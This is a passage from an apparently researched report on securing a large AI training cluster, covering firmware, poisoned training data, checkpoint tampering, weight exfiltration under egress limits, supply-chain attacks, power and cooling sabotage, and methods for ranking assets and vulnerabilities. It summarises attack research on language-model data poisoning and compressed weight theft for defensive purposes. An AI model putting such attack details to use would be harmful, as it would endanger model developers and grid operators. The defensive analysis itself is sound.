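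According to Guo and Tomlinson, attacks on the UEFI become feasible when an attacker has full access to a server, either through its BMC or by renting the whole machine. Protecting the BMCs therefore also blocks one of the two routes to the UEFI. Operators can put the BMCs on a network that only a few administrators can reach, change the default passwords and install firmware updates promptly. The rental route is a concern for developers who lease servers, because a previous customer could have left malicious code in the UEFI, which wiping the disks won't remove.

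The main technical answer to both is a hardware root of trust, a component whose contents nobody can alter after manufacture. When the server starts, this component checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware and lets it run only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If any piece has been altered, its signature check fails, and the server can refuse to start or report the problem.

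The signature proves who made the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but a flaw the vendor introduced by mistake still passes every check. The chain also protects only the devices that take part in it. If each of the 12,500 servers has 20 devices with firmware, the operator has 250,000 pieces to verify and would have to automate the work. The operator could sensibly start with the BMCs and the UEFI, because they control the rest of the machine.

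If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains, which could include weights. Guo and Tomlinson also point to research on Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Researchers have shown that it works on GPUs and can badly damage a model's accuracy. Both dangers are greatest where customers share a machine. A developer that has whole servers to itself throughout a run faces them mainly at the start and end of the lease, or if an intruder is already running code on those servers.

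### The network between accelerators

Machines on the accelerator network write directly to one another's memory, so an intruder on one server may be able to read or alter gradients and weights on others, or generate enough traffic to delay everyone's work. Operators can divide the network so that each job reaches only its own servers, and can watch for connections between machines that have no need to communicate. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this monitoring but acknowledge that the system's speed and size make it hard.

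An attacker can disrupt a training run by stopping one group of accelerators, because the other groups have to wait for it. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 accelerator-hours. At $2 per accelerator-hour, each crash costs $100,000 before any repairs. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method called dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of the step that the failed machine lost, so the run doesn't have to go back to the last checkpoint. This helps with crashes, whether hardware faults or attackers cause them, but not with a server that keeps returning false gradients.

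Some developers now train one model across several sites, partly because no single site can get enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links its data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables. These links carry internal traffic outside the building, where an attacker could intercept it or pose as one of the sites. Encryption protects the contents and authentication at both ends stops an impostor, so links between sites should have both, even if the operator has decided that encrypting traffic inside each building would slow it too much.

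Such a link also weakens any alarm based on traffic volume. If two sites exchange two terabytes of gradients in each 30-second step, the link carries about 5.8 petabytes a day in each direction. A stolen copy of a two-terabyte model would add 0.03 per cent to that day's traffic. The operator would do better to restrict which machines may use the link and what they may send over it.

### Training data and checkpoints

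Training data can be worth stealing, but tampering with it, known as data poisoning, is probably the harder problem for the operator. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model during training stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. This suggests that, contrary to earlier expectations, a very large dataset does not dilute the effect of a few bad documents.

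Random spot checks are unlikely to find poisoned documents in a very large dataset. Suppose 500 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to succeed, and the operator inspects 10,000 documents at random. In a dataset of a million documents, the inspection has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document. In a dataset of a billion, the chance is 0.5 per cent, and the inspector would still have to recognise the document as poisoned. Large datasets therefore need controls on where documents come from and who can change them afterwards, such as a record of each source and a digital signature on each file when it arrives. The signature reveals later changes to a file, but not whether the file was already poisoned when it was signed.

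Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records from a file's arrival to its eventual influence on the weights. Tracing that influence is ambitious, because training mixes the effects of all the data. A record of which files the cluster used at which step is more realistic and already valuable. If an operator learns on day 60 that a poisoned file entered the run on day 40, it can return to a checkpoint from day 39 and lose about three weeks. Without the record, it may have to start again. If a model learns from a continuous stream of data, rather than from data already in storage, an attacker can also hold up training by blocking the stream.

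Checkpoints expose the model to all three harms, because an intruder can copy, alter or delete them. Guo and Tomlinson recommend sorting raw data, intermediate data and models by the protection they need, and keeping a history of who opened each version. Checksums can reveal an altered checkpoint quickly if servers share the work. A processor that computes checksums at 2 gigabytes per second needs almost 17 minutes for a two-terabyte file, but 1,000 servers that each check their own share need about a second. The operator has to keep the checksums, or the keys that sign them, where an intruder in the storage zone can't reach them.

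An attacker can use an altered checkpoint to run commands on the servers that load it, as well as to spoil the model. Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can carry commands that run when someone opens the file. In a training cluster, thousands of servers may load the same checkpoint within minutes. Operators can guard against this by using formats that store only numbers, or settings that block embedded commands. Smith and Ingram warn that some up-to-date libraries still open older, unsafe files for compatibility, so updating the library isn't enough by itself.

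### Getting the weights out

An intruder who reaches the weights through any of these routes still has to move them out of the building. An egress limit, or cap on outgoing traffic, is one of the few defences that work regardless of how the intruder got in. Because the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples is so large, a limit can stretch its theft over weeks and give the operator more chances to notice.

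Operators can set a lower limit on the outbound data rate of a training cluster than on that of a site that serves customers, because during a run the cluster needs to send out little more than logs and measurements. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would have copied less than half of the model by the end of a 90-day run.

The calculation assumes the thief must take all two terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the modelled time to steal a model from months to days. They modelled servers that answer customers' requests and tested compression on small open models, so they did not measure theft from a frontier training cluster. Still, their result shows that an operator shouldn't base its limit on the size of the file on disk.

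Suppose a thief could shrink the two-terabyte file tenfold. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, the theft would take less than two days instead of 18 and a half. With a 2 per cent daily chance of detection, the thief's overall risk of being detected would fall from 31 per cent to under 4 per cent. To make the theft take 18 and a half days again, the operator would have to lower the cap to 1 megabit per second. That may be acceptable during training but impossible for a busy commercial service, which is a further reason to keep training and the commercial service apart.

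An egress limit needs exceptions for links between training sites and for the transfer of the finished model. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, a case that Brown and colleagues leave out of their model. For thefts that succeed anyway, they favour forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. They found these cheap and fairly robust, but watermarks are most useful against thieves who fear legal action, and a foreign intelligence service may not.

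### Software and hardware supply

A training cluster runs a lot of code that its operator didn't write. One compromised package can reach many organisations at once through a channel they trust. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public library of Python software. The package had the same name as a component of PyTorch, the widely used framework for training models, and by default the installation tool preferred the public version. Smith and Ingram write that the package collected usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from users' home folders, and sent them to the attacker. Engineers often keep access keys in such places, so a malicious package on one laptop can let an attacker take over an account on the cluster.

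The affected version was the nightly build, which contains each day's newest changes, so a cluster that used only tested releases would have avoided it. Operators can also keep an internal library of approved packages and let the cluster install only from there. Staff then have to spend time examining each new version while researchers wait. The delay protects against attacks that other people discover within days, but not against one that stays hidden for a year.

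An attacker can also target the systems that build training software. Smith and Ingram describe configuration errors in the build system for TensorFlow, another training framework, that could have let an attacker publish malicious releases under the project's own name. Verifying the published checksum would not have exposed such a release, because the checksum would have matched. The operator's remaining defence is to test new software in isolation and watch what it tries to contact.

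Outside models are another supply-chain route for attack. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and such files were still appearing there in early 2025. Smith and Ingram recommend using reputable sources, verifying checksums or signatures, scanning for hidden code and testing each model in an isolated environment before it reaches a production system. A developer that trains from scratch needs few outside models for the main training run, but its researchers may download them for experiments on the same cluster.

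Hardware is harder to check. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers may tamper with servers, accelerators and network equipment before delivery, and that demand for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. A hardware root of trust can reveal altered firmware, but it may miss a change to the chip itself that leaves the firmware intact. The largest customers can demand factory inspections, while smaller operators can do little more than buy from suppliers with good controls and keep records of each component.

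A supplier can also do damage by delivering late. Gladstone's report, as TIME describes it, says that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical data-centre parts, and predicts that deliveries of generators and transformers will slow if China wants to hold back American AI. Lead times for power cables and large transformers already roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). If an attack destroys such a part, each extra month of waiting for a replacement adds a month to the outage.

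### Power and cooling controls

An attack on the operational technology (OT) that runs power and cooling mainly causes disruption, which can be severe. It doesn't expose the weights. According to Help Net Security, racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. If 200 litres of water circulate through such a rack and the system stops removing heat, the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius in less than three minutes. Staff can't respond that quickly, so the servers need automatic shutdown that works even when the building's control system reports normal conditions. Other sensible defences are a separate network for the controls, manual operation as a fallback, and physical limits that no software command can override.

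TIME reports Gladstone's estimate that this kind of sabotage, costing as little as $20,000, could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The public version of Gladstone's report redacts the details, and nobody outside has verified the estimate. Gladstone says its team visited a data centre with former US special forces and spoke to operators and national security officials. It also says the team learned of an attempted attack on one component of a similar facility, which would have shut down the whole site for months if it had succeeded. Gladstone does not name the component or the company.

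Even if the claim is correct, it describes an impact, not its likelihood. If the owner writes off the $2 billion evenly over five years, an outage of six to 12 months would waste $200 million to $400 million. At a 1 per cent annual chance, a $300 million outage would add $3 million a year to the expected loss, as much as all the ordinary outages in the earlier hypothetical example. At 0.01 per cent, it would add $30,000. The operator can't tell from a redacted report which probability is closer, but it can ask its engineers which component would take longest to replace and whether a spare exists.

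Two engineering studies from 2026 examine the danger that an attacker could use a data centre's electricity demand against the power system. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, consider someone who rents many machines in a shared facility and makes their power use rise and fall together. They had no large GPU cluster, so they used 20 servers with ordinary processors, drawing about 9 kilowatts in total. They scaled the measured power up to an average of one gigawatt and fed the result into a real-time simulation of Saudi Arabia's transmission network, with 799 connection points and 73 generators.

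In the worst case, when the attacker controlled every server, demand alternated between about 0.82 and 1.1 gigawatts, with brief spikes beyond that range. The proposed defence finds the jobs responsible and staggers them so that their peaks and troughs cancel. It cut the typical size of the swing from 199 to 31 megawatts and reduced the disturbance at a nearby generator by 70 per cent. Alexakis and colleagues also ran a small authorised test on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers, again without GPUs. A laboratory about a kilometre away measured a voltage oscillation of 0.2 volts, which shows that the effect extends beyond the building, although it was harmless at that scale.

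The extrapolation is the weak point, because a gigawatt of accelerators, batteries and cooling may not respond like 20 servers scaled up more than 100,000 times. But the general effect is real, and Song and colleagues note that data centres have already caused grid oscillations without any attacker.

A cluster used by one developer for a single training run has no hostile tenants, but its accelerators already work in step. In Alexakis and colleagues' facility model, one large training job makes power demand swing by 58 per cent of its average, compared with 12 per cent for many unrelated jobs. They also simulated two sites, each running one training job, and coordinated them to reduce voltage disturbances on the grid between them. The typical disturbance fell by 61 per cent, but one of the jobs ran 6 per cent slower. At that speed, a 90-day run would take almost 96 days. The developer would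 bear the delay, while much of the benefit would go to other users of the grid.

The second study, *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), examines a data centre with its own small power system of solar panels and batteries. The attacker sends requests that make the AI service use unusual amounts of computing, and at the same time alters the settings of the inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. Yu and colleagues tested this combined attack only in simulation, with a load of about 20 kilowatts.

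Neither half of the attack made the system unstable alone at any time in five simulated days. Together, the two halves could destabilise it, but seldom reliably. Of 7,200 one-minute points, only 41 were highly vulnerable, meaning that an attack would succeed under at least 90 per cent of the conditions considered, weighted by confidence. When Yu and colleagues simulated an attack inside one of these short windows, the inverter's frequency, normally 50 hertz, swung between 37.8 and 61.35 hertz. Outside the windows, it stayed between 49.79 and 50.65 hertz.

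The attack needs both malicious customer requests and tampered inverter settings. In this model, an operator could defeat it by blocking remote changes to those settings, which is much simpler than judging which requests are malicious. A cluster used only for training receives no customer requests, so the study applies to it only indirectly. Its load still changes, for example when a run stops and restarts, and a tampered inverter might cope badly with that too, but Yu and colleagues did not model training.

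Attackers can also strike the building itself. Help Net Security reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain and contributed to regional outages. Firewall and inverter settings can't protect a training run from a missile, but a recent checkpoint stored at a distant site preserves most of the work. The extra copy adds a risk of theft, which can be reduced by encrypting it and storing the key elsewhere.

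## Ranking assets by the damage their loss would cause

An operator that can't guard every route into a cluster equally needs to know which assets matter most. An asset's criticality is the damage that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. It is the impact term in the risk formula and doesn't include likelihood.

An asset's price is a poor guide to the damage its loss would cause. A server with eight accelerators is expensive, but a cluster with spare servers can lose one and resume work within the hour. The digital key that proves a checkpoint is genuine costs almost nothing, but losing it could cast doubt on a whole training run. NIST, MITRE and Idaho National Laboratory have each published a method for identifying critical assets, though none wrote theirs for training clusters.

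### Down from the goals and back up

NIST's method starts from documents that most organisations already have, such as goals, budgets, legal duties, contingency plans and system designs. Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018), in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, divide the work into five stages:

1. **Write the procedure.** The organisation decides who will do the analysis and which events, such as a newly discovered flaw, will trigger a review.
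2. **Rate the workflows.** Managers state the goals and map the activities that serve them. For a training cluster, the goals might be "finish the run" and "keep the weights secret", and the workflows would include preparing data, training, and saving and restoring checkpoints.
3. **Rate the systems.** System architects list what each critical workflow needs. Training needs the scheduler, for example, and recovery needs the checkpoint store.
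4. **Rate the components.** Engineers do the same for the parts inside each critical system.
5. **Check from the bottom up.** The analysts trace what a faulty or compromised component would do to its system, then to the workflow and the goals, and correct the earlier ratings.

At stages two to four, the analysts consider each item in five operating states: not working, impaired, normal, working faster or producing more than normal, and doing something unintended as well as its usual job. In a training cluster, the last state can be the worst. If the scheduler stops, the current job may continue until a server fails, which may take less than a day at this scale, and then nobody can restart the job. An intruder who controls the scheduler could let the job run normally while using the scheduler to start a program that copies checkpoints. An operator that considered only outages would rate the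 scheduler by the training time lost and overlook the theft.

The output is a criticality level for each system and component, and a period for which the level is valid. Paulsen and colleagues suggest that organisations could use combined scores such as 1.3.2, for a component rated 2 in a system rated 3 in a project rated 1. They also say that a component generally ranks no higher than the most critical system it supports. If 1 is the top rating, the component in this example can't rank above 3, however much its system depends on it.

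A purely top-down analysis can rank a component too low if the analysts miss a connection. For example, a baseboard management controller (BMC) looks like part of the maintenance system, which a training run could do without for days, so it might get a low level. When the analysts work back up from components to systems, they should notice that BMCs control every server and that many come from one supplier. Paulsen and colleagues include a search for shared components and suppliers in the final stage for this reason.

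Only a small number of components are expected to receive a high rating. But because one stalled group of components holds up the whole training run, an analyst could put every server, switch and cable in the top class. A sensible correction is to account for how long the operator would need to replace each part. A server with a spare then ranks lower, while an electrical transformer that takes a year to arrive stays near the top.

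Analysts use their own judgement to choose the scale, thresholds and level of detail, so two competent teams could rate the same cluster differently. Suppliers may refuse to disclose how their products work. In that case, Paulsen and colleagues suggest extensive testing, contractual assurances, or assuming that the component is critical and adding protection around it. The last option seems the most realistic for BMC firmware whose code the operator can't inspect.

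### Tracing dependencies through the cluster

MITRE, the US non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, calls its method Crown Jewels Analysis. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) explains how to use it on the equipment that controls electricity, water, heating and cooling. The information comes mainly from interviews. Managers know the goals, operators know the processes and network administrators know the devices, but often nobody understands how the goals, processes and devices depend on one another.

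Analysts use the interviews to draw a map with four layers, in which mission objectives depend on operational tasks, tasks depend on system functions, and functions depend on assets. The experts then weight each link by how much the upper item would be impaired if the lower one failed, using four levels: total failure, significant degradation, partial loss with a workaround, and little or no loss. MITRE (2021) advises healthcare organisations to read the map downwards to find dependencies and upwards to find impacts.

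In a training cluster, "finish the run" depends on the task of resuming after a crash. That task depends on the function of checking that a checkpoint is sound, which in turn depends on the signing key. "Keep the weights secret" depends on limiting who can read checkpoints, which depends on checking identities, which depends on the identity server that stores accounts and permissions. An invented but plausible set of ratings looks like this:

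| Asset in an attacker's hands | Finish the run | Keep the weights secret |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight accelerators | Workaround: switch to a spare | Degradation: part of the weights exposed |
| Scheduler | Failure: no job can restart | Failure: a hostile job can read checkpoints |
| Management network and BMCs | Failure: every server at risk | Failure: a path into every server |
| Key that signs checkpoints | Little loss until a checkpoint comes under suspicion, then failure | Little or no loss |
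| Key that decrypts checkpoints | Failure if the attacker destroys every copy | Failure if the attacker also has the files |
| Identity server | Degradation: staff locked out | Failure: the attacker can grant itself access |
| Cooling controls | Failure: servers shut down | Little or no loss |

The scheduler and the management network can rank above any individual accelerator, because an attacker could use either one to stop all 100,000 accelerators and end the training run. This would be easier than attacking the 12,500 servers one at a time. Securing these two systems also protects the accelerators.

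To turn the map into a ranking, Kertzner and colleagues use established engineering techniques, including the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which experts compare items two at a time. A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose an operator gives secrecy a weight of 0.7 and finishing the run 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, its experts rate the loss of the identity server at 0.9 for secrecy and 0.5 for finishing, and the loss of the cooling controls at 0 and 1. The scores are

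identity server: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

cooling controls: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

If the operator swaps the two weights, the identity server's score falls to 0.62 and the cooling controls' score rises to 0.70, which reverses their order. The operator's senior managers should set these weights, because nobody can work out from engineering knowledge whether secrecy matters more than speed.

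Analysts can also use software to simulate the failure of several assets at once, which matters for backups. Losing one of two checkpoint stores is a minor problem, but losing both may force the operator to restart the training run from the beginning. If the same administrator's password opens both stores, an attacker who steals it can destroy both, so the account belongs near the top of the list.

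MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis* says the method finds dependencies "too subtle for less rigorous methods to detect". Kertzner and colleagues support this claim with simplified examples rather than a comparison with other methods, and experts can't describe a dependency that none of them knows about. An operator could test its dependency map by switching off one service at a time in a small trial cluster. To look for attack routes rather than failures, it could remove machines one by one from an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder can take.

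### Data, gradients and test results

A list of machines leaves out assets that exist only as files or messages. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sorts these into eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, model validation criteria, validation results, and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate *η* in the training formula. Model parameters include gradients as well as weights, so they constantly cross the accelerator network.

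The three Intel researchers trace how control over one asset gives an attacker control, usually weaker, over others. An attacker who can rewrite the training data can influence the model but can't set its weights directly, and one who controls only one of many data sources has less influence. The researchers also distinguish four degrees of reading an asset: reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring its properties from indirect signs, and observing only when and how often it is used. An intruder on one server might read a small fraction of the weights, which is far too little to run the model but may reveal how the developer designed it.

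Validation results are easy to underrate. Engineers use them to adjust hyperparameters, so false results can lead the operator to spoil a healthy run. Genuine results are also useful to an attacker because they show where the model is weak. An assessor using the NIST and MITRE methods might rank a results database as only a reporting tool unless they ask who acts on the reports.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system. This claim is easy to defend for tampering, because the model derives from the data, but doubtful for theft. A rival that steals a large collection of public web pages still has to pay for training, which it could avoid by stealing the weights. A single ranking for tampering and theft would hide this difference.

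### Starting from the worst events

Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering to help utilities resist sabotage (Oberhaus, 2025). The method starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get in.

The first of the four phases of consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) produces the ranking. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker already has physical access, every password, expert knowledge of the equipment and ample resources. The team then defines which events count as serious. An electricity company might set the threshold at a transmission outage that costs more than $1 million to repair. A training operator might choose any event that sets the run back by more than ten days.

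Next, the team lists events that would cross the threshold and discards those that a cyberattack couldn't cause. Freeman and colleagues recommend looking at bottlenecks, at automated controls that people can't replace by hand, and at equipment that is the same everywhere. BMCs are a good example of the last. If malicious firmware disables all 12,500 and a technician needs half an hour to repair each one, the repairs would take 6,250 hours, or 39 days for twenty technicians working eight hours a day.

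The team scores each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria, each with a weight that is usually between 1 and 3. In the laboratory's example, the severity is

(3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost) ÷ 70

where 70 is the highest possible total. "Integrity" here means how confident the owner is that it has restored the system to a sound state. Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to an accident at a new power plant, where a power interruption disabled the control system, the turbine lost its lubricating oil and the owner lost $42 million. They score it 1 for area, 5 for duration, 3 for breadth, 3 for integrity, 1 for safety and 3 for cost, which gives 38 out of 70, or 54 per cent.

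The firmware attack might score 5 for area, duration, breadth and integrity, 3 for cost and 0 for safety, for a total of 58 points, or 83 per cent. Secret theft of the finished weights might score 3 for integrity, because the intruder may still be inside, 3 for cost and 0 for everything else, for a total of 9 points, or 13 per cent. Few developers would accept a ranking that puts the theft below the firmware attack.

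The formula fails here because the laboratory's experts designed the criteria for disrupted services, and Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to adapt them. Adding a seventh criterion for irreversible disclosure, weighted 3, does not change the ranking. The maximum rises to 85 and the theft scores 24 points, or 28 per cent, but the firmware attack still scores 68 per cent, even if that attack discloses nothing. Summing the criteria gives a low total to an event that is disastrous in only one way. The operator can avoid this by ranking thefts and disruptions separately, or by treating any event with a 5 for disclosure as high-consequence whatever its total.

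Ignoring likelihood means the team doesn't have to decide whether an attack has a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance, which there is rarely enough evidence to tell. It also keeps the team from dismissing an event because a firewall should prevent it. However, the list can't show whether an expensive fix is worth buying, since a near-impossible event may rank at the top.

In the later phases, the team maps the systems behind each top-ranked event, works out what an attacker would need to know, and looks for an engineering change that eliminates the consequence. In a training cluster, that change might be a heat cut-off that no software can override, or checkpoint copies on storage that nobody can rewrite. Freeman and colleagues warn that the documents the team gathers would also guide an attacker, so the completed analysis also needs protection.

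### What a restart costs

The integrity criterion matters a great deal in training, because an operator that suspects tampering has to decide how far back to go. At the assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, the invented cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $4.8 million a day, or $432 million for a 90-day run. If tampering forces the operator to abandon its work on day *t*, and the newest checkpoint it trusts dates from day *s*, the lost computing time costs

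$4.8 million × (*t* − *s*)

With no trusted checkpoint, *s* is zero and the operator starts again. On day 60, that costs $288 million.

To recover from tampering, an operator needs a checkpoint from before the tampering began, not just from before someone noticed it. In the earlier example, a poisoned file entered on day 40 and was discovered on day 60. An operator that kept only the last ten days of checkpoints would have to suspect every copy and would lose the full $288 million. Keeping the checkpoint from day 39 would reduce the loss to 21 days, or $100.8 million. In general, a trusted checkpoint from day *s* saves $4.8 million × *s* compared with starting again. If a checkpoint takes up 15 terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping it costs $375 a month.

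The signing key can therefore be worth far more than the hardware around it. If an attacker copies the key, the operator can no longer prove which checkpoints are genuine, and in the worst case *s* falls to zero. A second set of checksums on a machine that the attacker can't reach would restore that proof and make the key less critical. An asset's criticality depends on what else the operator can fall back on, so it changes with the design.

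The same daily figure gives the cost of other events. The 39 days of BMC repairs would cost about $187 million in idle accelerators. If false validation results persuade engineers to discard ten days of good training, the loss is $48 million, even though nobody has tampered with the weights. An operator deciding whether to interrupt a suspicious run can also use the figure to estimate the cost of stopping.

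These sums cover only computing time. If each day's delay also costs the developer $5 million in sales, the 21-day setback rises from $100.8 million to $205.8 million. An owner that has already bought its accelerators doesn't pay the $4.8 million again, but it loses whatever else it could have used them for.

### Why stolen weights need a different measure

After a theft, the owner still has its weights and needs no restart, so the replacement cost is close to zero. Neither that figure nor the $432 million cost of the training run is the right measure of the owner's loss. The $432 million is roughly what the thief saves on computing, which needn't equal what the owner loses.

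The harm from stolen model weights comes from what other people do with their copy. A rival that uses them to sell a cheaper service might cost the developer $50 million a month in sales for the ten months until the developer's next model is ready, or $500 million in all. A thief without the servers to run the model might cause no commercial damage until it sells or publishes the weights. A hostile state might use the model for cyberattacks on third parties, who would bear most of the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses would therefore protect the weights less than the public would want.

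A checkpoint's value to the operator and its value to a thief also change at different times. A checkpoint from day 10 is worth $48 million to an operator that has to go back that far, but probably little to a thief, because the model is still poor. The operator has good reason to keep such early copies during the run. Once the run is over and the operator has checked and backed up the final weights, it has little need for the late checkpoints, but a thief would want them almost as much as the finished model, so deleting them removes a target with almost no downside.

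### Knowledge that resists listing

All of these methods need a list of assets, but some of a developer's most valuable assets are hard to list. The report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on algorithmic insights, which covers 44 attack vectors, deals with techniques that may exist at once as code, as a document and in the heads of the people who devised them. A thief needs only one of these forms, so the researchers decline to match particular defences to particular types of insight.

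They describe four properties that affect how exposed an insight is: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded or remembered, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Two more affect its value to a thief: how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay ahead of what others discover. More valuable insights don't appear to be easier to protect. For example, someone could explain the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

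Six of the 44 vectors are not on RAND's list for model weights. They include former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. None of these would appear in a dependency map of the cluster, because someone carries the asset out in their memory.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank insights or estimate what their theft would cost, but a figure they cite allows a rough estimate. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained a year's worth of insights could match the $432 million run for about $153 million. Unlike stolen weights, the insights would also help with the thief's next model. However, the thief would need a cluster, data and capable engineers to benefit, and the advantage would disappear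 as others made the same discoveries.

The main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. At the rate of theft assumed earlier, one person in 10,000 a year, a training recipe that 3,000 people know has a 26 per cent annual chance of being stolen. If the developer divides the recipe into five parts, each known to a separate group of 600, the chance that at least one part is stolen is still 26 per cent. The chance that all five are stolen in the same year is less than one in a million, provided the thieves act independently. They would not be independent if a foreign service recruited in every group. Compartmentalisation also can't protect an insight that fits into one sentence, because it can't be divided.

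The five insight security levels correspond to the attacker classes OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the first two mostly extend ordinary good practice, including need-to-know access. Level 3 adds formal classification, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these measures may need government support. They would seriously hinder research, which relies on people discussing unfinished ideas.

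If a developer thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its insights, it can choose, for example, level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights. Choosing a higher level for the insights than for the weights would be hard to justify, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

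## Scoring weaknesses and choosing fixes within a budget

An operator that has rated its assets knows what it most needs to protect, but it still has to decide what to repair first. A scan of a large cluster can find thousands of known software flaws. Most organisations start with public scores, which are listed by CVE identifier, a unique number for each publicly known vulnerability.

### Severity: CVSS

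The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker would exploit the flaw, including whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help, and rates the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none. In the current version, 4.0, analysts rate the damage separately for the vulnerable system and for the systems beyond it, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. The second rating is important for a management controller (BMC), from which an intruder can move into the server.

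These answers produce the base score, which is the same for every organisation. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the standard, describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. A flaw in the firmware of 12,500 working BMCs has the same base score as the same flaw in one spare server on a shelf. An organisation can refine the score with threat metrics, which reflect what attackers are doing, and environmental metrics, which reflect its own systems. If it leaves these out, the formula uses the worst case for both, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

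Many organisations stop at the base score. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US national vulnerability database, calls this "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. FIRST introduced labels to make the omission visible. They range from CVSS-B, for the base score alone, to CVSS-BTE, for a score that also includes threat and environment. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists other additions, such as ratings for human safety and for how hard it is to recover from an attack, but these don't change the score.

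An operator can't use even a complete CVSS score as either factor in the formula risk = likelihood × impact, because the score isn't a probability or a sum of money. Attackers aren't twice as likely to use a flaw rated 8 as one rated 4, and the flaw rated 8 won't necessarily do twice the damage.

### Exploitation: EPSS and the known-exploited list

Attackers ignore many severe flaws. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using as part of a longer attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses this by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

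Each score comes with a percentile, and the two are easy to confuse. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a score of 90.534 per cent, which is its chance of being exploited, and is at the 95th percentile, which means that 95 per cent of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. Flaws with low scores can also pose a considerable risk together. If 20 flaws each have an independent 2 per cent chance of being exploited within 30 days, there is a 33 per cent chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them in that time.

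The current version is EPSS V5. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives its release date as 15 June 2026 and claims a 23 per cent improvement over the previous version. Empirical Security generates the scores, so it is assessing its own product.

EPSS estimates the likelihood that anyone will exploit a flaw anywhere, not whether a particular attacker will use it against a particular cluster or how much damage that would do. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) measured the previous version against evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. A flaw that a state uses once, in secret, would not appear in such evidence, so a low score is much more reassuring about criminal gangs than about an OC5 operation.

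A simpler source is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. It records past exploitation rather than predicting future exploitation. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw: it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update.

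A flaw can be dangerous long before it meets all three. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that CISA added six flaws to the list on 26 August 2026, including two from 2015 and one from 2019. A patch for another, in a Citrix network product, had been available since 30 June, 57 days earlier. The dates don't show when attackers first used these flaws, but an operator that patches only listed flaws may have left some of them open for years. The list also doesn't cover unreported zero-days, stolen passwords or bribed engineers.

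### Deadlines: SSVC

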